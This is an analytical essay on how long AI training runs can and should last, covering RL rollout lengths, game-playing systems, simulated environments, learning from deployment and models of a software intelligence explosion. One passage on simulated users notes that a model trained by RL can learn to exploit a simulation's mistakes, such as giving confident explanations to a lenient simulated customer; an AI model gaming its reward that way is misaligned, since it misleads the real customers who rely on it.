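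General Reasoning's KellyBench tests models' decisions over a longer period by giving them a simulated £100,000 to bet on a season of Premier League football matches. At the time of the talk, every frontier model tested had lost money on average. Chengxi Taylor blames the losses on training that concentrates on programming and other procedural tasks, which often have few acceptable solutions. The losses are only weak evidence of poor long-term judgement, because most people would also struggle to beat a betting market.

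Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts the approach of teaching skills in advance. He observes that laboratories pay companies to build environments where models practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if models were about to learn as people do. Training in advance may still be cheaper for common skills, since a developer pays once and every copy of the model benefits. It is less suitable for skills that depend on months of experience with a particular company or project.

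Current time horizons don't show whether training on short tasks prepares a model for much longer ones, because METR's tasks are too short and the much larger software tasks are easy to check. A better test would be to train a model only on tasks of up to a day, then give it month-long projects that it can't divide into separately checkable parts. If it failed most of them, developers might have to train on month-long tasks. If rollouts lasted 30 days, a maximum lag of seven updates would allow eight updates every 30 days. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take about ten years, unless the model could get through a month's experience in much less than a month.

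## Can training experience run faster than real time?

When people say that AI systems gain experience faster than real time, they often mean only that many copies practise at once. If 1,000 copies each work for an hour, the developer collects 1,000 hours of experience in an hour, but none of it covers the second hour of a task. A rollout takes less time only if the copy running it gets through the task faster.

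The two kinds of acceleration multiply:

experience gained per hour = number of copies × speed of each copy

Speed here is relative to the task's ordinary pace. Only the speed of each copy affects the minimum serial time.

### What the game-playing systems did

OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in ten months, averaging 250 years a day over the 180 days when training was running. At normal speed, that would take about 91,000 simultaneous games. But Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they ran the games at about half normal speed because slightly more than twice as many then fitted on the same machines, which implies about 180,000 games at once. All the acceleration came from running games in parallel, and each game took longer than a game between people.

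A training game could last two hours, and the system went through about 220,000 versions of the weights. If the trainer had waited for a complete game before each update, training could have taken 50 years. Instead, the machines sent the trainer 34 seconds of play about once a minute. The trainer could use these fragments because a critic estimated how the rest of the game would go, and because the reward included intermediate events such as collecting resources. Earlier in the project, the machines had sent only complete games. The data were sometimes several hours old by the time the trainer used them, and Berner and colleagues found that updates based on them were often useless or destructive.

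DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, also relied on parallel games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that each agent trained on 16,000 simultaneous matches for 44 days. They don't give the speed of the matches, but it can be estimated. The trainer processed about 50,000 agent decisions a second and used each one twice, so about 25,000 were new. Decisions were an average of 370 milliseconds of game time apart, which gives about 9,250 seconds of play per second of training, or 0.6 seconds in each match. The matches therefore seem to have run somewhat slower than normal, if the trainer used all the data they produced. For an earlier version, bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days.

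AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, played individual games much faster in training than in matches. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, at 40 milliseconds per move. In matches against other programs, it had a minute per move. A typical game of 80 moves would have taken about three seconds in training and 80 minutes in a match.

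| System | Training time | Experience | Games at once | Speed of each game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 180 days | 45,000 years | about 180,000 | 0.5× |
| AlphaStar, each agent | 44 days | about 1,100 years | 16,000 | about 0.6× |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | about 6,700 years | about 4,300 | 1,500× |

The table measures AlphaZero's experience as if each move took one minute, as in its matches. Most of the figures for simultaneous games, speed and years are calculated from published figures.

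AlphaZero could play so quickly in training because a computer can apply the rules of chess almost instantly, and because it searched only 800 positions per move, compared with about 4.8 million in a minute of match play. A developer could similarly train a language model on short chains of reasoning and let it reason for longer in use. This could lower the model's performance ceiling, since the ScaleRL runs with longer rollouts reached higher ceilings.

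### How fast language models work

Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about one token a second. A language model generating 50 tokens a second writes about 50 times as fast, but its speedup on whole tasks is smaller because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning where a person would pause briefly, and it also has to wait for programs to run.

There are few direct comparisons of how long AI agents and people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the basis for METR's time horizons, uses completion times for people but success rates for AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says only that agents are typically several times faster than people, and that the ratio varies with the model, the task and the setup.

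If "several" means five, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in about 3.2 hours. With a maximum lag of seven, 1,000 updates would then take at least 17 days, compared with 83 days at human speed. This estimate may be optimistic, because METR describes agents as much faster when they solve a task. Failed attempts can take a long time, and they delay a batch as much as successful attempts of the same length.

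Faster generation would shorten rollouts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a small programming model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras's unusually large chips. At that speed, INTELLECT-3's longest rollouts would take about one minute to generate instead of 22. The blog post *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) puts the model's speed at roughly 15 times that of the full GPT-5.3-Codex at a high reasoning setting.

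Part of that gain comes from using a smaller, less capable model. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that the smaller model scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 77.3% for the full model. A developer training the full model can use faster chips to generate its rollouts, but can't simply substitute the smaller model, because RL depends on how the full model's own choices turn out.

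Speculative decoding uses a small model without giving up the large model's quality. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those up to the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each drafted token 80% of the time and the drafts are four tokens long, each pass produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

instead of one. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time too. In its standard form, the method gives every possible answer the same probability as the large model would alone, so it suits RL. But the large model changes during training, and if the small one doesn't keep up, more drafts will fail. The gain also shrinks when the chips are already busy with many rollouts, so the method should help most with the last few stragglers in a batch.

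Running many rollouts at once on a chip produces more tokens in total but makes each rollout slower, so developers don't always want the fastest rollouts. Berner and colleagues likewise chose total output over speed when they slowed their games down. Giving up total output for speed makes sense only when a run is close to its minimum serial time, and INTELLECT-3's run was not.

### The part that doesn't speed up

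Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, including one hour of waiting for a program to compile and its tests to run. A model that thinks 20 times as fast does the other seven hours of work in 0.35 hours. It still waits an hour for the computer, so it finishes the task in 1.35 hours, 5.9 times as fast as the person. Even a model that thought instantly would take an hour, so no model could be more than eight times as fast.

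This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction w of the original time is waiting that can't be shortened, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

In this example w is 1/8.

| Thinking speed | Time for the task | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 hours | 1× |
| 5× | 2.4 hours | 3.3× |
| 20× | 1.35 hours | 5.9× |
| 100× | 1.07 hours | 7.5× |
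| Instant | 1 hour | 8× |

At 20 times human speed, the model spends 74% of its time waiting, so better tools help more than faster thinking. If the developer halves the wait to 30 minutes, perhaps by running the tests in parallel, the task takes 0.85 hours and the overall speedup rises to 9.4 times. If the wait stays at an hour, thinking at 100 times human speed raises the overall speedup to only 7.5 times.

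Current programming runs may not have reached that point. In two of the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, generating text took most of the rollout time, even in the run where the model used tools often. Faster generation would therefore shorten such rollouts almost in proportion, at least at first.

By the same calculation, RL on month-long projects could fit within the time limit if the model thinks fast enough. A month of human work is about 20 eight-hour days, and a model doesn't need nights or weekends off. If every day's work resembled the example, a model that thinks 20 times as fast as a human would finish the project in 27 hours. With a maximum lag of seven, 1,000 updates would then take about 141 days instead of ten years, which is within the roughly 170 days left for RL under the 8.6-month opportunity-cost limit. At five times human speed, the project would take 48 hours and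 the updates would take 250 days, which exceeds the limit.

These figures assume that the model never waits for anything slower than a compiler. If the project includes even one message to a customer who takes a week to reply, every rollout lasts at least a week, and 1,000 updates take 2.4 years no matter how fast the model runs.

### What sets a task's pace

Some tasks involve far more waiting than others. The rollout lengths in the table are assumptions about how long each rollout would still take if the model generated tokens very quickly.

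| What sets the pace | Example | Shortest rollout | 1,000 updates, lag of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Proving a theorem | 20 minutes | 1.7 days |
| Slow tools | Compiling and testing a large program | 1 hour | 5 days |
| Human replies | Agreeing a design with a customer | 1 day | 125 days |
| Laboratory work | Growing cells | 1 week | 2.4 years |
| Markets | Waiting for quarterly results | 90 days | 31 years |

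In software tasks, developers can shorten the wait for tools by buying faster machines or testing only the parts of a program that changed. Machine-learning research tasks are harder to speed up because the model often has to wait for another training run to finish. Steps in Frontis-MA1 took most of an hour or longer for this reason. A model can practise on smaller experiments, but their results may not hold at full scale.

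A developer can also pay people to reply quickly. INTELLECT-3's run used about 2.5 million rollouts. If each needed five minutes of someone's attention, the run would take about 208,000 hours of work, which would cost roughly $10 million at $50 an hour. A large laboratory could afford this for ordinary conversations. Hiring surgeons or chip designers would be much harder. Paid staff also may not behave like real customers.

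Laboratory work is harder to speed up because cells grow at their own pace, although a model can plan other experiments while it waits. As an extreme example, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says it might take 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. It reports that optimists and sceptics about fast AI progress mostly agree that such experiments will cause delays.

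Training on market tasks can run faster than real time when the outcomes are already on record. KellyBench, a football betting test, takes a model through a whole season without waiting for the matches. But the model may remember the results from pretraining, and a historical record can't show how other investors would have reacted to a large trade. Past data are therefore better for practising small bets than for learning to run a company.

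### Simulated users and learned world models

Developers can avoid waiting for people or laboratories by simulating them. A second language model can play a customer and reply in seconds. For a physical process, the developer can train a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action, and let the main model practise on its predictions. In both cases, the skills learned in simulation have to carry over to the real setting.

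OpenAI Five is good evidence that experience with simulated opponents can prepare a system for real ones. It trained only against copies of itself, yet it beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but the record is still strong. OpenAI Five could also play alongside human teammates, although it had never trained with any.

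Only the opponents were simulated, however. The game had the same rules in training as in the matches, and Berner and colleagues could run the current version whenever its publisher changed it. Nobody has the exact rules of a customer's behaviour or a chemical reaction. Robotics is a closer test, because a simulation of physical objects is never exact. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, and the skill worked on a real hand. But the task was narrow, and the basic physics in robotics is well understood.

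Training in a simulation may still require a lot of real data, as AlphaStar shows. DeepMind had an accurate copy of StarCraft II, but each agent began by imitating human play in 971,000 recorded games. In a simplified experiment, the complete method earned a rating of 1,540, while a version without human data earned 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer player. The agents could improve on what they had learned from people by playing copies of themselves, but this practice didn't replace the human data.

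A model can also learn to exploit a simulation's mistakes. If a simulated customer accepts any confident explanation, RL will reward confident explanations, and the model will fail with customers who check. Variety in training helps prevent this. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, with randomly varied heroes and equipment. AlphaStar's training included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. A developer could similarly simulate impatient, confused and dishonest customers, but it has to know what real customers are like to get the mix right.

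Transformer describes a disagreement about how far this approach can go. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to learn mostly in digital environments, with a few human-made tasks to confirm that the skills generalise. He argues that an efficient learning method must be possible because people need little data to learn a new field. For example, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo needed to train its cars.

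Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects that gathering enough data to begin training would take months and that the first attempt would fail. Other sceptics think the problem is circular, because models can't simulate messy settings until they understand them, and can't understand them without data from those settings.

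Davidson's example shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that current training methods are close to achieving it. The teenager also starts with about 16 years of experience of the physical world. Reed's objection is stronger for skills that nobody has written down than for those that leave detailed records, such as customer support or programming.

Even an imperfect simulation could save a great deal of time, because most updates would no longer have to wait for real experience. Suppose the developer collects a month of real data, builds a simulation from it and trains the model there for hundreds of updates. The improved model then tries things that the data don't cover, so the developer collects another month of data and corrects the simulation. Ten rounds would require ten months of waiting, compared with ten years if each update had to wait for month-long rollouts.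 Ten months is still longer than the 8.6-month limit, but the developer could collect some of the data before the run begins.

Building good simulations takes time too. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes training environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that the main constraint is human expertise. For example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warned that developers who try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

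### Learning from deployment

Once a model is in use, a developer can learn from the work it does for customers. A million people may use it on the same day, on real tasks that no one had to invent, and they have already paid for the computing. This gives the developer a lot of experience in parallel, but each interaction can still go only as fast as the customer does.

Suppose a model completes a million programming tasks a day, and it takes 30 days to find out whether each code change caused problems. After the first month, the developer receives a million results a day, all for work the model did at least a month earlier. As with month-long rollouts, a maximum lag of seven updates would allow only eight updates every 30 days. Having ten million customers would make each update less noisy, but the results would still take 30 days to arrive.

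The developer can use earlier signals, such as whether the customer kept the code or undid it within an hour. It can also use the month-old results to train a critic to predict the eventual outcome of today's work. This resembles how OpenAI Five learned from fragments of games. But OpenAI could check a Dota critic's predictions against finished games within hours, whereas the developer would have to wait a month to discover that customers had started using the model differently.

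Reusing data that is slow to collect helps only to a limited extent. In early training of small-scale versions of OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the system from learning to play well at all. AlphaStar did use its data twice, with corrections for the age of the weights that produced it.

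Real interactions are also harder to score than practice tasks. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a customer normally asks once and accepts or rejects the answer. Many customers leave without saying whether the answer worked. The developer could replay customers' tasks in a sandbox and have the model attempt each one several times. This works only for tasks the developer can copy, and it could often have simulated those without customers.

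Finally, a developer has to test new weights before giving them to customers, so it can't release them every few minutes. If it releases one version a week, the model can go through about 37 versions in 8.6 months. Each release can include several updates, but they all rely on behaviour from earlier versions. Releases have to be slower for tasks where mistakes are dangerous. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attribute decades of development to the safety and practical constraints on each round of learning. A larger fleet collects more miles in a day, but engineers still have to show that each new version is safe before it drives around other people.

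## What happens to run length if AI speeds up AI research?

Better algorithms let a developer train a given model faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. Frontier runs still grew about 1.4 times longer each year, because developers used the savings to train better models instead of finishing sooner.

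If AI systems take over much of the research, algorithms could improve far faster. A given model would then take even less time to train, and a long run would go out of date sooner, both of which favour shorter runs. The speed of AI progress would depend partly on how short developers can make these runs, because a better training method invented by an AI system brings little benefit until someone trains a model with it.

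### Best run length when software improves faster

The opportunity-cost limit is 1 divided by the combined growth rate of chips and software. The table shows this limit for faster rates of software progress, assuming chip performance per dollar still improves by a factor of 1.35 a year.

| Software progress | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 3× a year (Epoch AI, 2025) | 8.6 months |
| 10× a year | 4.6 months |
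| 100× a year | 2.4 months |
| Doubling every month (about 4,100× a year) | 1.4 months |

These figures are calculated from assumed rates of progress and are not forecasts. The tenfold rate may already be realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all software progress. The two faster rates are hypothetical. If progress is accelerating, the relevant rate is the one on the day the run starts.

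Shorter runs also use less compute. On the same cluster, a 1.4-month run performs about a sixth as many operations as an 8.6-month run. But if software efficiency doubles every month, the developer makes up that loss in less than three months.

### Retraining in a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software produces better AI researchers, so progress keeps accelerating without more chips. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examined whether training time would prevent one. He estimated that a frontier run then took about three months and that one to two years passed between frontier models.

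Suppose a new model takes 12 months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but training still takes three months, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2. Training then takes up 71% of the cycle, and speeding up research further can save at most another 1.2 months.

Davidson argues that developers can use some of the software gains to shorten training. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Ignoring retraining, his median estimate is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training must then take half as long to keep up, which uses one more doubling, so the pace doubles every six software doublings instead of five.

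A short calculation shows what the extra doubling costs. If the first software doubling takes time d, and the pace doubles every N doublings, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is

total time = d / (1 − 2^(−1/N))

This gives 7.7d when N is 5 and 9.2d when N is 6, an increase of 19%, which matches Davidson's estimate of about 20%. Retraining adds proportionally more time in faster scenarios. In a much more explosive scenario, where the pace doubles with every software doubling, it raises N from 1 to 2 and the total time by 71%.

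Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same argument in terms of successive runs. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could make the next run a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, the total time stays below 2/(1 − 0.75), or eight months, however many runs there are. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months. They acknowledge that a developer might not be able to shorten every run and still have enough gains left for progress to accelerate.

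### The toy model

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, with less reassuring results. It starts when a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP has produced an AI system that can do all AI research. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The version with retraining splits computing power equally between research and training, while the version without it uses all computing power for research and assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately.

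The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite. A real system would reach some limit first, so the differences between columns are more informative than the values themselves.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
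| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, whereas in the theoretical analysis it takes only 20% longer. This happens because new training at first adds little to a model that has already trained for 100 days. After 60 days, each FLOP of training is worth four of the original ones, but the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. After 100 days, it has grown 2.5-fold.

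The two methods give different results mainly because they assume different starting points. In the theoretical analysis, runs have been getting shorter as progress sped up, so they are already short when AI takes over the research. In the toy model, software progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast while runs still take 100 days. The toy model's result therefore applies if automation arrives abruptly, before developers have had time to adjust.

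The opportunity-cost rule suggests that they would adjust. When software doubles every month, the best run length is 1.4 months, or about 42 days, which is much closer to the 30-day case. Even in that case, retraining doubles the length of the explosion. Part of that delay comes from giving half the computing power to training, which the theoretical analysis doesn't count separately.

The toy model's exact numbers deserve little weight. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note, and the note gives growth after 200 days as 13-fold in a table but 100-fold in the text.

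Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later added retraining to a larger simulation by replacing N with N + 1. They estimated a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year with retraining, and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the chances were 19% and 17%. Retraining doesn't lower the chances, perhaps because replacing N with N + 1 also makes progress slow more gradually as software approaches its limits. Since the simulation assumes this rule, it isn't independent evidence that developers could shorten their runs.

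### Starting from scratch and improving without training

Eth and Davidson explain that training in their toy model is continuous and cumulative, as if the developer kept resuming from a checkpoint with better algorithms, rather than restarting from scratch as the post's title suggests. Starting again would take longer. On day 60, when each FLOP is worth four, a new run with half the computing power would need 50 days to match the original model. Before that run finished, effective training in the cumulative version would pass 2.5 times the original model's.

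Other omissions make the estimates too slow. Developers can apply better prompts, tools and inference methods to an existing model within days. If all improvements were like this, the column without retraining would apply. A realistic mix of improvements would give a time between the columns, for example between five and 16 months when the pace doubles every three software doublings.

Davidson suggests that fine-tuning might also count as nearly immediate. That was more plausible when RL was a small addition to pretraining, which is no longer always the case.

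### When runs stop getting shorter

Davidson's theoretical analysis also assumes that developers can run enough of the training in parallel to halve its duration. He states this assumption in passing and warns that without it, retraining could slow the intelligence explosion much more.

RL may not meet this condition. A more efficient algorithm shortens the minimum serial time only if it needs fewer updates, uses shorter rollouts or tolerates more lag. If it only halves the computation in each update, the chips finish sooner and then sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes.

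Some current runs could be much shorter. INTELLECT-3's RL took about ten days, compared with an estimated minimum of 27 hours, so the developer could halve its duration about three times. But a run with day-long rollouts, 1,000 updates and a maximum lag of seven would take at least 125 days. Neither adding chips nor reducing the arithmetic per update would shorten it to 1.4 months.

The best run length therefore limits the tasks a model can practise. Suppose half of each run goes to RL, with 1,000 updates and a lag of seven. The longest rollout can then take about 25 hours if software improves 3-fold a year, 13 hours at 10-fold, seven hours at 100-fold, and four hours if software progress doubles every month. Developers would have less time to train models on long research projects as progress sped up, which is when those projects would matter most. Faster generation would help, except where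 rollouts have to wait for people or physical processes.

A minimum run length greatly increases total training time if progress requires many generations of models. In the example from Eth and Davidson, the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, so 20 runs take just under eight months. If no run can take less than a month, the first three take 4.6 months and the other 17 take a month each, for a total of 21.6 months.

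Progress could still accelerate, because each generation might bring a larger improvement than the last. In Davidson and Houlden's growth model, if returns to research are high enough to sustain an explosion, better AI researchers make more relative progress in a month than their predecessors did. A fixed minimum run length would rule out infinitely many generations in a finite time, but it would still allow large improvements in rapid succession. These could come faster if the minimum were a week than if it were half a year.

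### Waiting for data

A new model may also need data that don't exist yet. Transformer reports that Tom Reed expects delays in collecting data to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. He thinks AI research itself depends on skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as running huge clusters and judging which experiments are worthwhile. He also doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at inventing new paradigms. Dwarkesh Patel likewise expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

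Davidson replies to such objections in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI researchers to develop algorithms that learn from much less data, and argues that learning algorithms transfer between subjects even when trained networks don't. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. He adds that running more experiments doesn't require more data, because researchers can reuse the same data.

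He does expect some delays. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist, so the system would have to generate many examples before the next model could use the invention well. Developers also improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations. Once models surpass those experts, AI systems must use computing time to produce something better.

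Davidson argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Davidson's argument is convincing for data that AI systems generate themselves, because faster systems should produce it faster. But faster software wouldn't shorten the time needed to record people at work. He estimates that 1,000 people recording their work in a given job for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. He places this after the explosion, when AI learns jobs outside AI research. If developers needed such recordings earlier, four months of collection would take nearly three times as long as a 1.4-month run. The developer could train several models in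 the meantime, but without the new data.

Davidson considers another problem, which is that some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale. He suggests that if training compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress might be half as fast, which could very plausibly prevent the explosion. He classifies this as a shortage of compute, not data.

Shorter runs would make that problem worse, since each would use less compute on the same cluster. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

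capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and halving the run length cuts capability to a quarter. A developer would then have no reason to wait for better software, and the opportunity-cost limit would return to about 3.3 years, its value for chips alone. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that real algorithms behave this way. They note that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their compute was growing. If so, AI researchers with a fixed cluster might find different methods.

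### Are development cycles getting shorter?

AI systems already do much of the programming at leading laboratories. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's researchers also rely more on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending on them rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026).

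These figures measure AI use, not the speed of research. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and The Decoder reports that human code review is now the company's bottleneck. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives a more direct estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

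Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether such gains are large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are assumed to grow 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. The index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute increases about 2.7-fold. One more index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

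For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when AI's benefit was unclear, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If research is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic said in August, the same calculation gives at most 4% per point.

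The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year while research effort grows 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% estimate would then meet the condition, but the 4% estimate would not. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

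Better data would help, because the present estimates depend heavily on employees' beliefs about their own productivity. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, states that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

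Short gaps between releases don't imply short training runs, because a developer can release several models from one base or train them at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, according to Willison, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to R&D World. That gap of 39 days is far shorter than the one to two years that Davidson gave for the gap between frontier models in 2025, but the two models belong to different lines.

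Frequent releases can also bring smaller improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only one index point above Opus 4.7. The 16-point gain since February 2025 took no more than about 17 months, so one point is roughly a month of progress at the average pace. A laboratory could therefore release a slightly better model every month without progress speeding up.

The length of a full development cycle would be more informative. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends measuring it, along with how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. In its model, feedback determines whether an improvement grows or fades from one cycle to the next, so the same feedback produces much faster progress if a cycle takes one month instead of six. Laboratories could measure cycle length as the time from the start of one base model's pretraining to the start of the next, and separately report how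 much of that time went to training. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AI is shortening the training runs or only the research between them.

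## What do limits on training time imply for capability forecasts?

A limit on run length slows the growth of training compute, which slows gains in capability and delays when models reach a given milestone. The effect can weaken at every step, because developers can buy more chips or improve their methods, and the milestone may require less capability than forecasters assumed.

### From run length to compute

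If runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from about 5-fold to 5/1.4, or 3.6-fold, a year. The time needed for a 100-fold increase is

years = ln 100 / ln(yearly growth)

A 100-fold increase, about the gap in pretraining compute between successive GPT generations, would take 2.9 years at 5-fold annual growth and 3.6 years at 3.6-fold, a difference of nine months.

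Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share is only 21%, on a logarithmic scale, if run length grows 1.4-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold. The two figures differ because they cover different periods. At the average annual rates since 2018, 1.53-fold for run length and 4.2-fold for compute, the share is 30%. If longer runs supplied a third of today's 5-fold annual growth, compute would grow 2.9-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer, and a 100-fold increase would take 4.3 years.

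Ryan Greenblatt made a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). He expected compute growth to fall from 4.5-fold to about 3.5-fold a year, partly because runs would stop getting longer. As a check, he multiplied growth in spending (2.6-fold) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35-fold), which also gives 3.5. This check is weaker if the spending figure measures the cost of each run, because it would then already include the added cost of longer runs.

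A developer can keep compute growing 5-fold by adding chips faster. It then needs 1.4 times as many chips after one year as it would otherwise have had, about twice as many after two years, and 2.7 times as many after three. It also needs all the chips, power and buildings at once, although a shorter run frees them sooner for the next model.

The 3.6-fold figure is therefore a fair estimate only if the supply of chips doesn't respond. That condition may not matter for RL on long tasks, because extra chips can't shorten a rollout.

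Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has made a forecast that doesn't rely on longer runs. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), he assumes that pretraining always takes three months at 40% utilisation and estimates how much power a leading developer could devote to pretraining. The growth column is calculated from his figures.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth in a year |
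|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ | – |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2× |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× |

Compute grows 3.9-fold a year between the 2026 and 2028 models, then 2.2-fold a year until 2031, with all of the slowdown coming from the supply of chips and power. These figures are guesses based on reported data-centre plans, and they leave out RL, but they show that compute can grow quickly without longer runs and that its growth can slow for reasons unrelated to run length.

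Developers could then increase training compute by training for longer. A developer that pretrained for 8.6 months instead of three in 2031 would use 2.9 times as much compute, equal to about 16 months of growth at 2.2-fold a year. Greenblatt also expected laboratories to have this option after compute stops growing. The opportunity-cost limit would probably allow such long runs, since developers gain less by delaying a run when chips and methods improve more slowly.

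### From compute to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to convert lost compute into lost capability. At the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used, 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, lengthening runs by a factor of 1.4 is worth

6.5 × ln 1.4 ≈ 2.2 points a year

The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate, it would rise by about 13. This slowdown is modest compared with the uncertainty in the conversion.

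The calculation treats all sources of effective compute as interchangeable, which is doubtful. Greenblatt judged in May 2025 that most of the previous two years' progress had come from better algorithms. He thought a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. He put algorithmic progress on useful tasks at about 4.5-fold a year, but called this a guess made by eye. If he is right, capability depends less on compute than a simple count of FLOP suggests. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower growth in compute could eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

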